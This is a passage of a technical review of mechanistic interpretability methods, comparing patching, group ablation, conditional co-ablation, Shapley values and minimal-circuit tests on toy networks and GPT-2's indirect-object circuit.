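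The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their argument, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true direction does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the deletion test cannot separate the two directions in this toy network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can make the directions swap roles. In GPT-2, they have the additional evidence that patching the whole MLP does nothing useful.

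Wu and colleagues also criticised the measurements. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4% of answers, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a 50% fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference on the task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that a circuit often has several components contributing to one signal, and that three components of this strength together would reliably change the answer.

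The choice of measure affects Wu and colleagues' own results too. No single attention head in layer 8 could flip any answers, and the two most important heads together flipped less than 20%. They concluded that the heads have to act together. That could mean an AND gate, but contributions that add would give the same result if each were too small to flip an answer alone.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer, so its success isn't evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

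The two groups largely agree on where the name position is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, and patching the MLP flipped 4%. The groups disagree about what a successful patch shows. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could be described as containing two directions that both carry the name position and normally cancel out. Patching one of them stops them from cancelling, much as changing A would in the B = −A network if B could not respond. But they think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair as part of the model's mechanism. If a feature must help produce the normal output, they seem right not to count this direction, even though supplying it changes the answer.

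### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which patches work for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated an intervention to tell whether its success had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, matching a verb to its subject and choosing between "he" and "she".

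Two measures of how far an intervention moves activations from their natural values, one of which Grant and colleagues had used, did not identify the misleading interventions. On the pronoun task, these measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out successes that relied on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions often kept activations closer to their natural values than the genuine ones did.

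Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in only some of these cases.

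Searching for a direction made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that an optimiser will use such a pathway if one exists.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, also unmodified, Liu and Chen found possible cases when they barred DAS from the directions that genuinely carry the variable. About 30% of its successes at the last position on the verb task then depended on out-of-range activity. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't refute Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream rather than the neurons inside an MLP. Their check would also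 miss many pathways in which only the combination of values is unusual.

### What a paired test establishes

Even a patch that works through the model's normal mechanism doesn't show that the component is necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss the common inference from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". The patch shows that the components are sufficient to shift the output under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the output would have been different without them, or that no other components could have done the same.

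A review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Wording may explain part of this, since the strength of a claim was judged by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both denoising and noising as a practical step towards closing the gap. The four example networks and an AND gate show what the pair of results can reveal about a component:

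| Restoring it in a corrupted run | Removing it from a clean run | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restores output | Lowers output | A and B in the sum network, A in the counterweight network |
| Restores output | No change | A and B in the either-or network, A in the backup network |
| No change | Lowers output | A and B in an AND gate |
| No change | No change | B in the backup network |

A component can pass both tests without being the only one that matters, as A and B both do in the sum network. Joshi and colleagues note that necessity also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, and A in the backup network is an example.

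If restoring a component brings back the output but removing it changes nothing, something else must be able to produce the output without it. These results don't show whether that other component was already active, as in the either-or network, or became active only after the removal, as in the backup network. Restoring B as well would distinguish the two, because it brings back the output only in the either-or network. In a real model the experimenter would first have to find B, and neither restoring nor removing a fully dormant backup changes the output.

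## The view that components should be tested in groups

A dormant backup becomes visible once the component it stands in for is gone. If an experimenter removes A from the backup network, the output stays at 1, but removing B as well lowers it to 0. The group rule generalises this two-step test. Let Y(S) be the output when a set S of components is missing and everything else is free to respond. A component Z counts if there is some set S of other components for which

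|Y(S ∪ {Z}) − Y(S)| > τ

The set S may be empty, so every component that passes the plain removal test also passes this one. The table gives the results for u = 1.

| Network | Removing A alone | Removing A after B | Removing B alone | Removing B after A | Counts at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | A and B |
| Either-or | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | A and B |
| Backup | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | A and B |
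| Counterweight | −0.3 | −1 | +0.7 | 0 | A and B |

This rule counts every component in all four networks, which none of the earlier rules did. As a result, it doesn't distinguish between any of them, and the rows for the either-or and backup networks are again identical. The rule also counts A in the network where B = −A, because A changes the output once B is removed, even though the intact network always outputs 0.

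### Causes as members of a set

Philosophers and lawyers had already defined causes as members of sets. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient but not necessary, because something else could have started a fire. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

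Mackie also held that the short circuit was the cause of a particular fire only if the rest of its set was present and no other sufficient set was present. The last requirement rules out overdetermination, so neither A nor B would be the cause in the either-or network.

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, dropped that requirement in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under Wright's NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The first fire belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient without the second fire, but that set would not be sufficient without the first. The same reasoning applies to the second fire, so both fires are causes, as are A and B in the either-or network.

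The NESS test does not count the backup, however. In one of Wright's examples, someone shoots a man who is about to drink poisoned tea. The poison belongs to a set of conditions that would have killed him, but that set includes his drinking the tea, which he never did. Similarly, B = 1 would be enough to produce the output in the backup network, but B is actually 0. The group rule is more permissive because it lets the experimenter remove A and count what B does afterwards.

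Mueller doubts that theories of Mackie's kind would help interpretability, because the regularities they rely on are hard to distinguish from strong correlations. This seems less of a problem for a network than for a house fire, since an experimenter can intervene on the network's components directly and test whether a given group of them is sufficient for the effect.

### Completeness and minimality

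Wang and colleagues brought group tests into the study of language models. They worried that a model might run two identical circuits in parallel and give the right answer if either succeeded. A researcher who found only one of the circuits could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly while missing half of the mechanism.

Write M for the whole model and C for the proposed circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when mean ablation has removed everything outside C. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of C,

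|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small

The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same removals. Suppose the proposed circuit for the either-or network is A alone. The circuit and the network both output 1. Removing A changes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the network's output at 1, so the incompleteness is 1.

The circuit for indirect objects has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes such as the name movers, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then ran a greedy search, starting from an empty set and repeatedly adding whichever of ten randomly drawn heads increased that difference most. This produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The resulting sets mixed classes (one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token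 head), so the researchers could not say what their circuit was missing.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so comparing it with the intact model did not show that anything was missing. Removing random sets or whole classes of components from both the model and the circuit did, because the model then performed much better than the small circuit. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

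Their second criterion, minimality, guards against unnecessary heads. For every head v in the circuit there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large

The first major circuit study already applied the group rule inside the circuit, testing each head after removing others. For most heads, the others removed were the rest of the head's class. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 7.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24.

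Some heads passed less convincingly. When the other two name movers had already been removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as a pass because the criterion ignores the sign of the change. Removing either of the backups 9.0 and 11.9 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the intact model's value, even with a K chosen to make them matter. Anyone free to choose K can probably find a small effect for many heads. Testing heads outside the circuit with the same freedom would show how much evidence a pass provides.

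### Conditional co-ablation

An incompleteness score can reveal that a circuit lacks something without identifying the missing component. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for that component. The experimenter supplies a known set S, and the method ranks every other component u by how much more it matters once S is gone:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record the change in every logit, d(u) = z − z(u), where z is the list of intact logits and z(u) the list without u.
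2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record the further change, d(u | S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}).
3. Measure the size E of each change and subtract: score(u) = E(d(u | S)) − E(d(u)).

The size of a change d is

E(d) = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)², with d̄ = Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i. E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged and gives E = 0. Changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens have little effect on E. The method does not need gradients or the right answer to each prompt.

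The example networks have a single output, so the squared change in that output can stand in for E. With A as the known set, B's score counts as growth only in the either-or and backup networks, where it is 1. The score is 0 in the sum network and 0² − 0.7² = −0.49 in the counterweight network.

The method compares two states of the model because some measurements on the intact model cannot distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. The proof uses a network whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the known set is present and 0 once it is removed. Components b and n both have the value 1, but n has no effect on the output. While q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Both components then have the same activation, a derivative of 0 and a removal effect of 0, so any score calculated from these three quantities is the same for both. Once q = 0, removing b lowers the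 output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

The paper calls b perfectly dormant, but b is active throughout, and the output does not depend on it while q is 1. This case is closer to the either-or network than to the backup network. The argument extends easily to the backup network, though, where B is 0 in the intact state. A component that always stayed at 0 and fed the output in the same way would have an identical record.

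### Interaction terms

The second theoretical result concerns what the change in a component's effect contains. Let D(K) be the fall in output from removing the set K. The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their single effects don't explain:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

This is 0 in the sum network, 1 in both the either-or and backup networks, and 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7 in the counterweight network. For three components, the interaction is whatever the single effects and the pairs leave unexplained:

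I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

Larger groups follow the same pattern, with alternating signs. The effect of removing u after S is then exactly

D(u | S) = D(u) + Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset R of S

If S consists of the three name movers, the sum has seven terms for each candidate u: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring the terms separately would take many removals, but subtracting D(u) from D(u | S) gives their total at once.

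The formula is exact and doesn't assume that the network is linear. It holds for every network, so it can't be evidence for any particular mechanism. The total can hide interactions because those with opposite signs cancel, and a backup that takes over for one member of S might also depend on another.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit is a test case with known answers. The researchers supplied the three name movers as S, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked where the eight backups listed by Wang and colleagues came. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

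| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth in effect, all interactions (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Same, but with other sets of three heads as S | 0.40 |

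For the last row, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the logits. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. Using the difference in a gradient-based score between the two states worked almost as well (0.938), so comparing the states seems to matter more than how one measures each effect.

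Ranking heads by the difference between the two effects gave an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. Ranking them by the ratio instead put all eight in the top 20.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the same name movers. The researchers therefore made a second list from attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model alone. Three of its five heads were also on the first list, and conditional co-ablation found these five heads with an AUC of 0.983.

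That second list also indicates the limits of the proof about b and n, which covers only activations, derivatives and single removals. Other properties of an intact model can identify a backup. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the indirect object from the last position gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original list. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Only the attention ranking requires knowing in advance what name movers do.

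Removing the name movers and backups together did far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The intact logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all eleven heads was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, while the effects of random heads roughly added up. This is strong evidence that the two groups compensate for each other. About half the logit difference remained, and the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 71% of prompts, so other components must also be part of the mechanism.

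### Freezing and completing the circuit

A component can become more important after others are removed even if it repairs nothing. The researchers therefore removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, as they had done with the listed backups. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the listed backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random figure varied widely between draws.

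However, freezing the top eight heads from a gradient-based score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a listed backup. A large loss therefore shows that the frozen heads matter to the repair, but not that they took over the name movers' job. Some may instead counteract the name movers. Freezing the top eight heads ranked by change in direct effect caused a loss of 1.62, and that ranking repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7.

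The researchers also applied a version of completeness to this one removal. Let r(C) be the fall in the logit difference when the name movers are removed from the circuit C, and r(M) the same fall for the model M. The incompleteness is |r(M) − r(C)|. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the eight listed backups and 0.24 with the top eight from conditional co-ablation. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50.

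The lowest incompleteness score, 0.18, came from ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed, but that ranking's top eight included just one listed backup. A circuit can apparently match the size of the model's response with the wrong heads. The researchers also removed each ranking's top eight together with the name movers and compared the resulting predictions with those from removing the listed backups. Conditional co-ablation came closer, with a KL divergence of 0.17, against 0.46 for the ranking with the lowest incompleteness.

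### Other mechanisms and models

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The researchers removed four kinds of heads from GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), using three forms of prompt for each kind. They correlated each remaining head's score with the repair it carried in the freezing test. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score predicts little of the variation in repair between heads.

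The researchers also tested eight models from other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on text in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. Induction heads let a model predict the second copy from the first. After removing the four strongest induction heads, the researchers removed ten more heads chosen by each method. In all eight models, removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads.

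Random heads are an easy baseline to beat on this task. Removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the conditionally chosen heads in three of the eight models, and so did removing the ten heads with the largest single effects in the intact model. The best gradient-based score had a slightly higher average across model families. These results confirm that more heads support the task than the first four, but they don't establish that conditional removal is needed to find them.

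### Dividing the credit

The group rule gives a yes-or-no answer, while two older proposals give each member of a group a share. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) extends the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation with a degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes must change before any one of the others becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who supported the winner has a responsibility of 1.

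Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. For a network, imagine adding the components one at a time in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added. If v(S) is the output with only the components in S present, and there are n components in total, then

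φ(Z) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {Z}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain Z. With two components there are only two orders. In the counterweight network, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after B, so its value is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. B adds 0 if it comes first and −0.7 if it comes second, which gives −0.35. Together they make up the output of 0.3.

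In the table, responsibility is for the output being at least as high as in the intact network.

| Network | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-or | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Counterweight | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Shapley values describe the counterweight network well, since they show A pushing the output up and B pulling it down. In the backup network they give half the credit to B, which did nothing, because they depend only on the outputs after removals, and these are the same as in the either-or network. With two components, each one's Shapley value is its single removal effect plus half the interaction, and the interaction is 1 whether or not B was already active. Responsibility separates the two networks because its calculation includes B's actual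 value. B is already 0 in the backup network, so holding it at 0 changes nothing and k = 0 for A, whereas in the either-or network B first has to change from 1 to 0, so k = 1.

Both measures shrink as the number of copies grows. If ten components each computed u and any one of them could supply the whole output, each would have a responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/10. With enough copies, both values would fall below any fixed threshold for every component, and a researcher would again miss a variable that the output depends on completely. Treating the ten as a single component restores the value of 1, but the researcher must already know that they belong together.

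### The cost of testing groups

No method could try every group of heads in GPT-2 small, or every set of heads to freeze. Neuron Shapley, a method published by Ghorbani and Zou in 2020, instead averages a neuron's effect over many groups. Mueller thinks a greedy search is a reasonable compromise. But a greedy search can fail on redundant components, because when removing any one component has no effect, the search has no basis for choosing which to remove first.

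Small groups are easier to test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads once took 180 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that rate, testing every pair would take about a day and every group of three about a year. Pairs may often be enough, since the researchers still found the backups with an AUC of 0.94 when they supplied only one of the three name movers as the known set.

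Conditional co-ablation avoids the search by requiring the experimenter to supply the first set, and the result depends on choosing it correctly. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by their nearly direct effects on the output, so in practice this method relies on the rule of holding the rest of the network fixed. Mueller points out that preemption offers a starting point for choosing the first set, but that it is unclear where to look in cases of overdetermination. Denoising can supply a starting point for the either-or network.

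The choice of first set also determines which component is called the "backup". If the experimenter chooses B as the first set in the toy backup network, A's effect grows from 0 to 1, and A looks like the backup for B.

### Capacity and use in the backup heads

Even if computing power were unlimited, one could object that the group rule identifies components that could produce the output, including some that did not act. A component that could have acted but didn't may not belong in an explanation of what happened, and both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition exclude it.

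*Conditional Co-Ablation* argues instead that an explanation of a self-repairing model should include how its components redistribute work after damage. This is convincing when the goal is to remove a behaviour, because other components can take over if only the name movers are deleted. It is less convincing when the goal is to explain how the intact model chose "Mary".

Counting every capacity would also mean including many components. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduces MAPS, which uses only a head's weights to estimate what it can do. MAPS correctly classed the three name movers in GPT-2 small as copying names and the two negative name movers as suppressing them, but it also found that each of these five heads could implement many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, it identified 31 name-copying heads that an earlier circuit study had not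 labelled as movers. A head's ability to copy names is therefore weak evidence that it does so on a given task.

The real backup heads are a less extreme case than component B in the toy network, which is 0 on every input and so has a capacity that the intact network never uses. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and thought redundancy was more likely to appear when researchers look at only a small part of what a model was trained on. On this view, a head may look like a spare on one kind of sentence because the model mainly uses it on other text.

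There is some evidence for this besides Rushing and Nanda's cases of backups moving names on general text. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Most of the name movers and backups raised the score of the correct next token, which suggests that they copy more than names from context. On the indirect-object sentences, before any heads were removed, backup head 10.6 already put 29% of its attention on the right name and added 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rose to 0.21 once the name movers were removed.

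However, changing the prompts slightly does not bring the backups into the main circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined two variants of the task in which the indirect object also occurs more than once. The circuits for both variants had the same three name movers, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to be included. It is unclear how often the backups move names in ordinary text, because the cases that Rushing and Nanda found don't establish a rate.

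Whether a head is in use depends on the inputs, so a researcher can call it a spare for indirect-object sentences and still count it as part of how the model copies in general. This would settle the dispute for heads that are active on some inputs, but not for a component like B in the toy example. It may also not apply to every head that has been called a spare. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the heads in this circuit whose responses they could explain were already counteracting the signal before it was removed, which would make them counterweights rather than spares.

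## The view that features are the smallest set that still works

The group rule counts every component that could affect the output after some removal. A rival rule counts as few as possible. It takes the features behind a behaviour to be the smallest set of components that can produce that behaviour without the rest. To test a candidate set, one removes everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. This is a keep-only test. If v(S) is the output with only the components in S present, as in the formula for Shapley values, one looks for the smallest S for which

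|v(S) − v(all)| ≤ τ

The test is stricter than denoising because the components in S recompute their values from whatever input still reaches them. In the made-up "Nobel Peace" circuit, pasting in the neuron's clean value restores "Prize", but keeping only the neuron does not, because the head that supplies "Nobel" has been removed.

The table gives the results for u = 1, requiring the output to match exactly.

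| Network | Everything present | Only A | Only B | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| Either-or | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, or B |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, or B |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | A and B |

Removing one component at a time suggested that nothing in the either-or and backup networks carried u. The keep-only test avoids that mistake, because the output is 0 when both components are removed. But in each network it finds two smallest sets, each containing one component, and gives no reason to prefer either. In the backup network, B works alone only because removing A activates it.

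The counterweight network needs both components only because its output has to match the intact network's. If the output just had to be at least as high, A would be enough. Experimenters often score a circuit by its accuracy on a task, which also favours leaving counterweights out.

### A smallest set in a protein model

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies this view to ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model ranked methionine first for 57 of 63 test sequences, including random ones.

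To find the components responsible, they repeatedly removed the component whose removal lowered the logit for methionine least, until the prediction failed. Every component left at the end of this greedy search seems necessary, but removing components in a different order might have left a smaller set.

The circuit they found depended on the positions where they set outputs to zero. When they did this only at the hidden position, two attention heads formed the core of the circuit, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6. The model predicted methionine for every sequence with both heads present, for 50% with only the layer 1 head, and for 5% with only the layer 6 head. When they zeroed outputs at every position, the most common smallest set consisted of the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 and the attention layer in layer 6. Those MLPs prepare information at the start-of-sequence token, which the narrower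 removal had left untouched.

The smaller circuit also behaved differently from the model on other inputs. At positions inside a protein, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did in the tests. In the full model, other components promote other amino acids at these positions and outweigh the methionine signal. A keep-only test on first positions discards those components because the behaviour persists without them.

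The two-head core also understates how many heads carry information about position. In another experiment, Jedryszek and Crook made selected heads treat an internal position as the first one. Altering 12 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5 brought methionine back in 79% of cases, while altering only the first head their search selected did so in 6%. They describe these earlier heads as contributing redundantly, and a search for the smallest set can drop most of a redundant group.

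### Keeping and removing the same circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested circuits both by keeping them and by removing them. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so it should be easier to trace.

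For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15. They replaced everything else with its average activation over the training data. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from ordinary models with similar overall performance. One complete circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the researchers instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the tasks collapsed.

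This second test addresses redundancy directly. If removing a circuit destroys the behaviour, the rest of the network probably contains no complete substitute. (It could still contain one that other components suppress.)

However, a circuit can pass both tests and still contain a replaceable part. In the version of the either-or network where A and B both copy an earlier component E, the circuit made up of E and A passes both tests because removing E also silences B. But B would work just as well as A in that circuit. To discover this, an experimenter has to remove the circuit's members separately as well as together.

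Gao and colleagues found some redundancy in their own circuits. In a few cases they deleted apparently redundant nodes by hand and scaled up the rest, in effect treating several nodes as one. They warn that this can hide cases where the nodes also do different things, though they thought the redundancy in these cases was probably harmless.

### Joint removability

A circuit normally covers a whole task. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest set that works on each input, and they hold that set to a stricter test than a keep-only test. They divide a model's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the input activations and writes one direction in the output. A second neural network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every part at every position in the text.

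The importance sets how far one may shrink the part. An experimenter may multiply it by any factor m from g to 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1

A part with g = 1 must stay as it is, while one with g = 0 may be shrunk by any amount or removed. Ideally, the model's output should stay nearly the same for every combination of permitted factors. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to cause the most damage it can. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards 0.

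Setting every factor to its lowest permitted value gives a keep-only test, so joint removability includes that test and adds many others. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the others are needed with an example of two parts that cancel out. If A writes u and B writes −u, removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unused under a keep-only test. But removing only one changes the output, so both have an importance of 1 under the stricter condition.

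In practice, the extra combinations make a large difference. Given "The princess lost", their 67-million-parameter model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". A keep-only search found six parts that raise this to 0.895 with all other parts removed. But when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for adversarial removals kept 150 parts. As in the protein model, the smallest working set leaves out competing pathways. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

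Keep-only tests also missed an important part of another computation. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant layer 1 attention parts from the full model lowered this to 0.015, but in a keep-only test, the circuit without those parts still gave ">" a probability of about 1.

### Two copies in the example networks

We can use the four example networks to work out what joint removability implies for redundant parts. The derivations are toy cases in which parts A and B have importances g_A and g_B.

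With u = 1, the output of the either-or network is min(1, m_A + m_B). It stays at 1 for every permitted combination if it does so in the worst case, where both factors take their lowest values. The condition is therefore

g_A + g_B ≥ 1

The two importances cannot both be 0, so the method cannot treat both copies as unused. But it could give all the importance to A, all of it to B, or some to each. The choice depends on the penalty, which is the sum of gᵖ over all the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues lower p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training.

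| Importances of A and B | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 1 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

Early in training, the penalty is lowest for an even split. When p reaches 1, five-eighths of the way through, the penalty is the same for every split that adds up to 1. After that, it is lowest when one copy gets everything, but A and B are interchangeable, so it is the same whichever copy that is.

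A second penalty complicates this by discouraging parts from being important too often, since a part that is always important may be doing several jobs. Suppose u = 1 at 100 positions in a batch. With the weights used in the paper and importances of 0 or 1, the two penalties total about 433, up to a constant factor, if A is credited every time. They total about 384 if A is credited at 50 positions and B at the other 50. If the importance network can detect some other difference between the positions, it could therefore lower the total by crediting A in one context and B in another, even though both copies do the same thing in both contexts.

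The method also learns where to divide the weights. If both copies are in the same weight matrix and read the same direction, a single part can contain them both. The output is then min(1, 2m), and that part needs an importance of only 0.5, less than A would need on its own. Copies in different matrices can't merge this way. Bushnaq and colleagues have a later step that groups parts which tend to be important together, but it would have no basis for joining two copies if only one of them was ever assigned any importance.

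For the backup network, B responds to whatever remains of A, so the output is m_A + m_B(1 − m_A). The loss compared with the intact output of 1 is

(1 − m_A)(1 − m_B)

This is 0 for every permitted combination only if g_A = 1 or g_B = 1. The solutions with the lowest penalty give one component an importance of 1 and the other 0, whatever the value of p. One of these solutions assigns all the importance to B, even though B contributes nothing in the intact network. It is valid because B compensates exactly for any reduction in A.

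Bushnaq and colleagues also measure how strongly a part responds to the activations in the intact model, which would expose this case. B's response would be 0, and a response of 0 with an importance of 1 would suggest a dormant backup.

In the other two networks, all the importances must be 1. Any reduction in A or B changes the output of the sum network, and it also changes the output of the counterweight network when the other component is intact.

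### How strictly a trained model meets the condition

The derivations assume that the output never changes, but a trained decomposition meets this condition only approximately. The KL divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. Some removals allowed under the importances therefore change the output drastically.

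Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. Many parts that a model isn't really using on an input still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary can change the answer by keeping only the parts whose noise pushes the output in one direction. The 150 parts in the "princess" example may therefore include some that matter only under such unlikely removals.

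Their model contains parts with overlapping functions. In layer 1, two parts help attention find the word "it" when a verb such as "is" follows. One specialises in "it", while the other also responds to "there" and "here" and misses some cases of "it" that the first catches. The two are partially redundant, and both can be important on the same input. Exact ties like the one in the either-or network may be rare in practice, but near-ties would be enough to make the choice depend on small chance differences in training.

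### Several smallest sets

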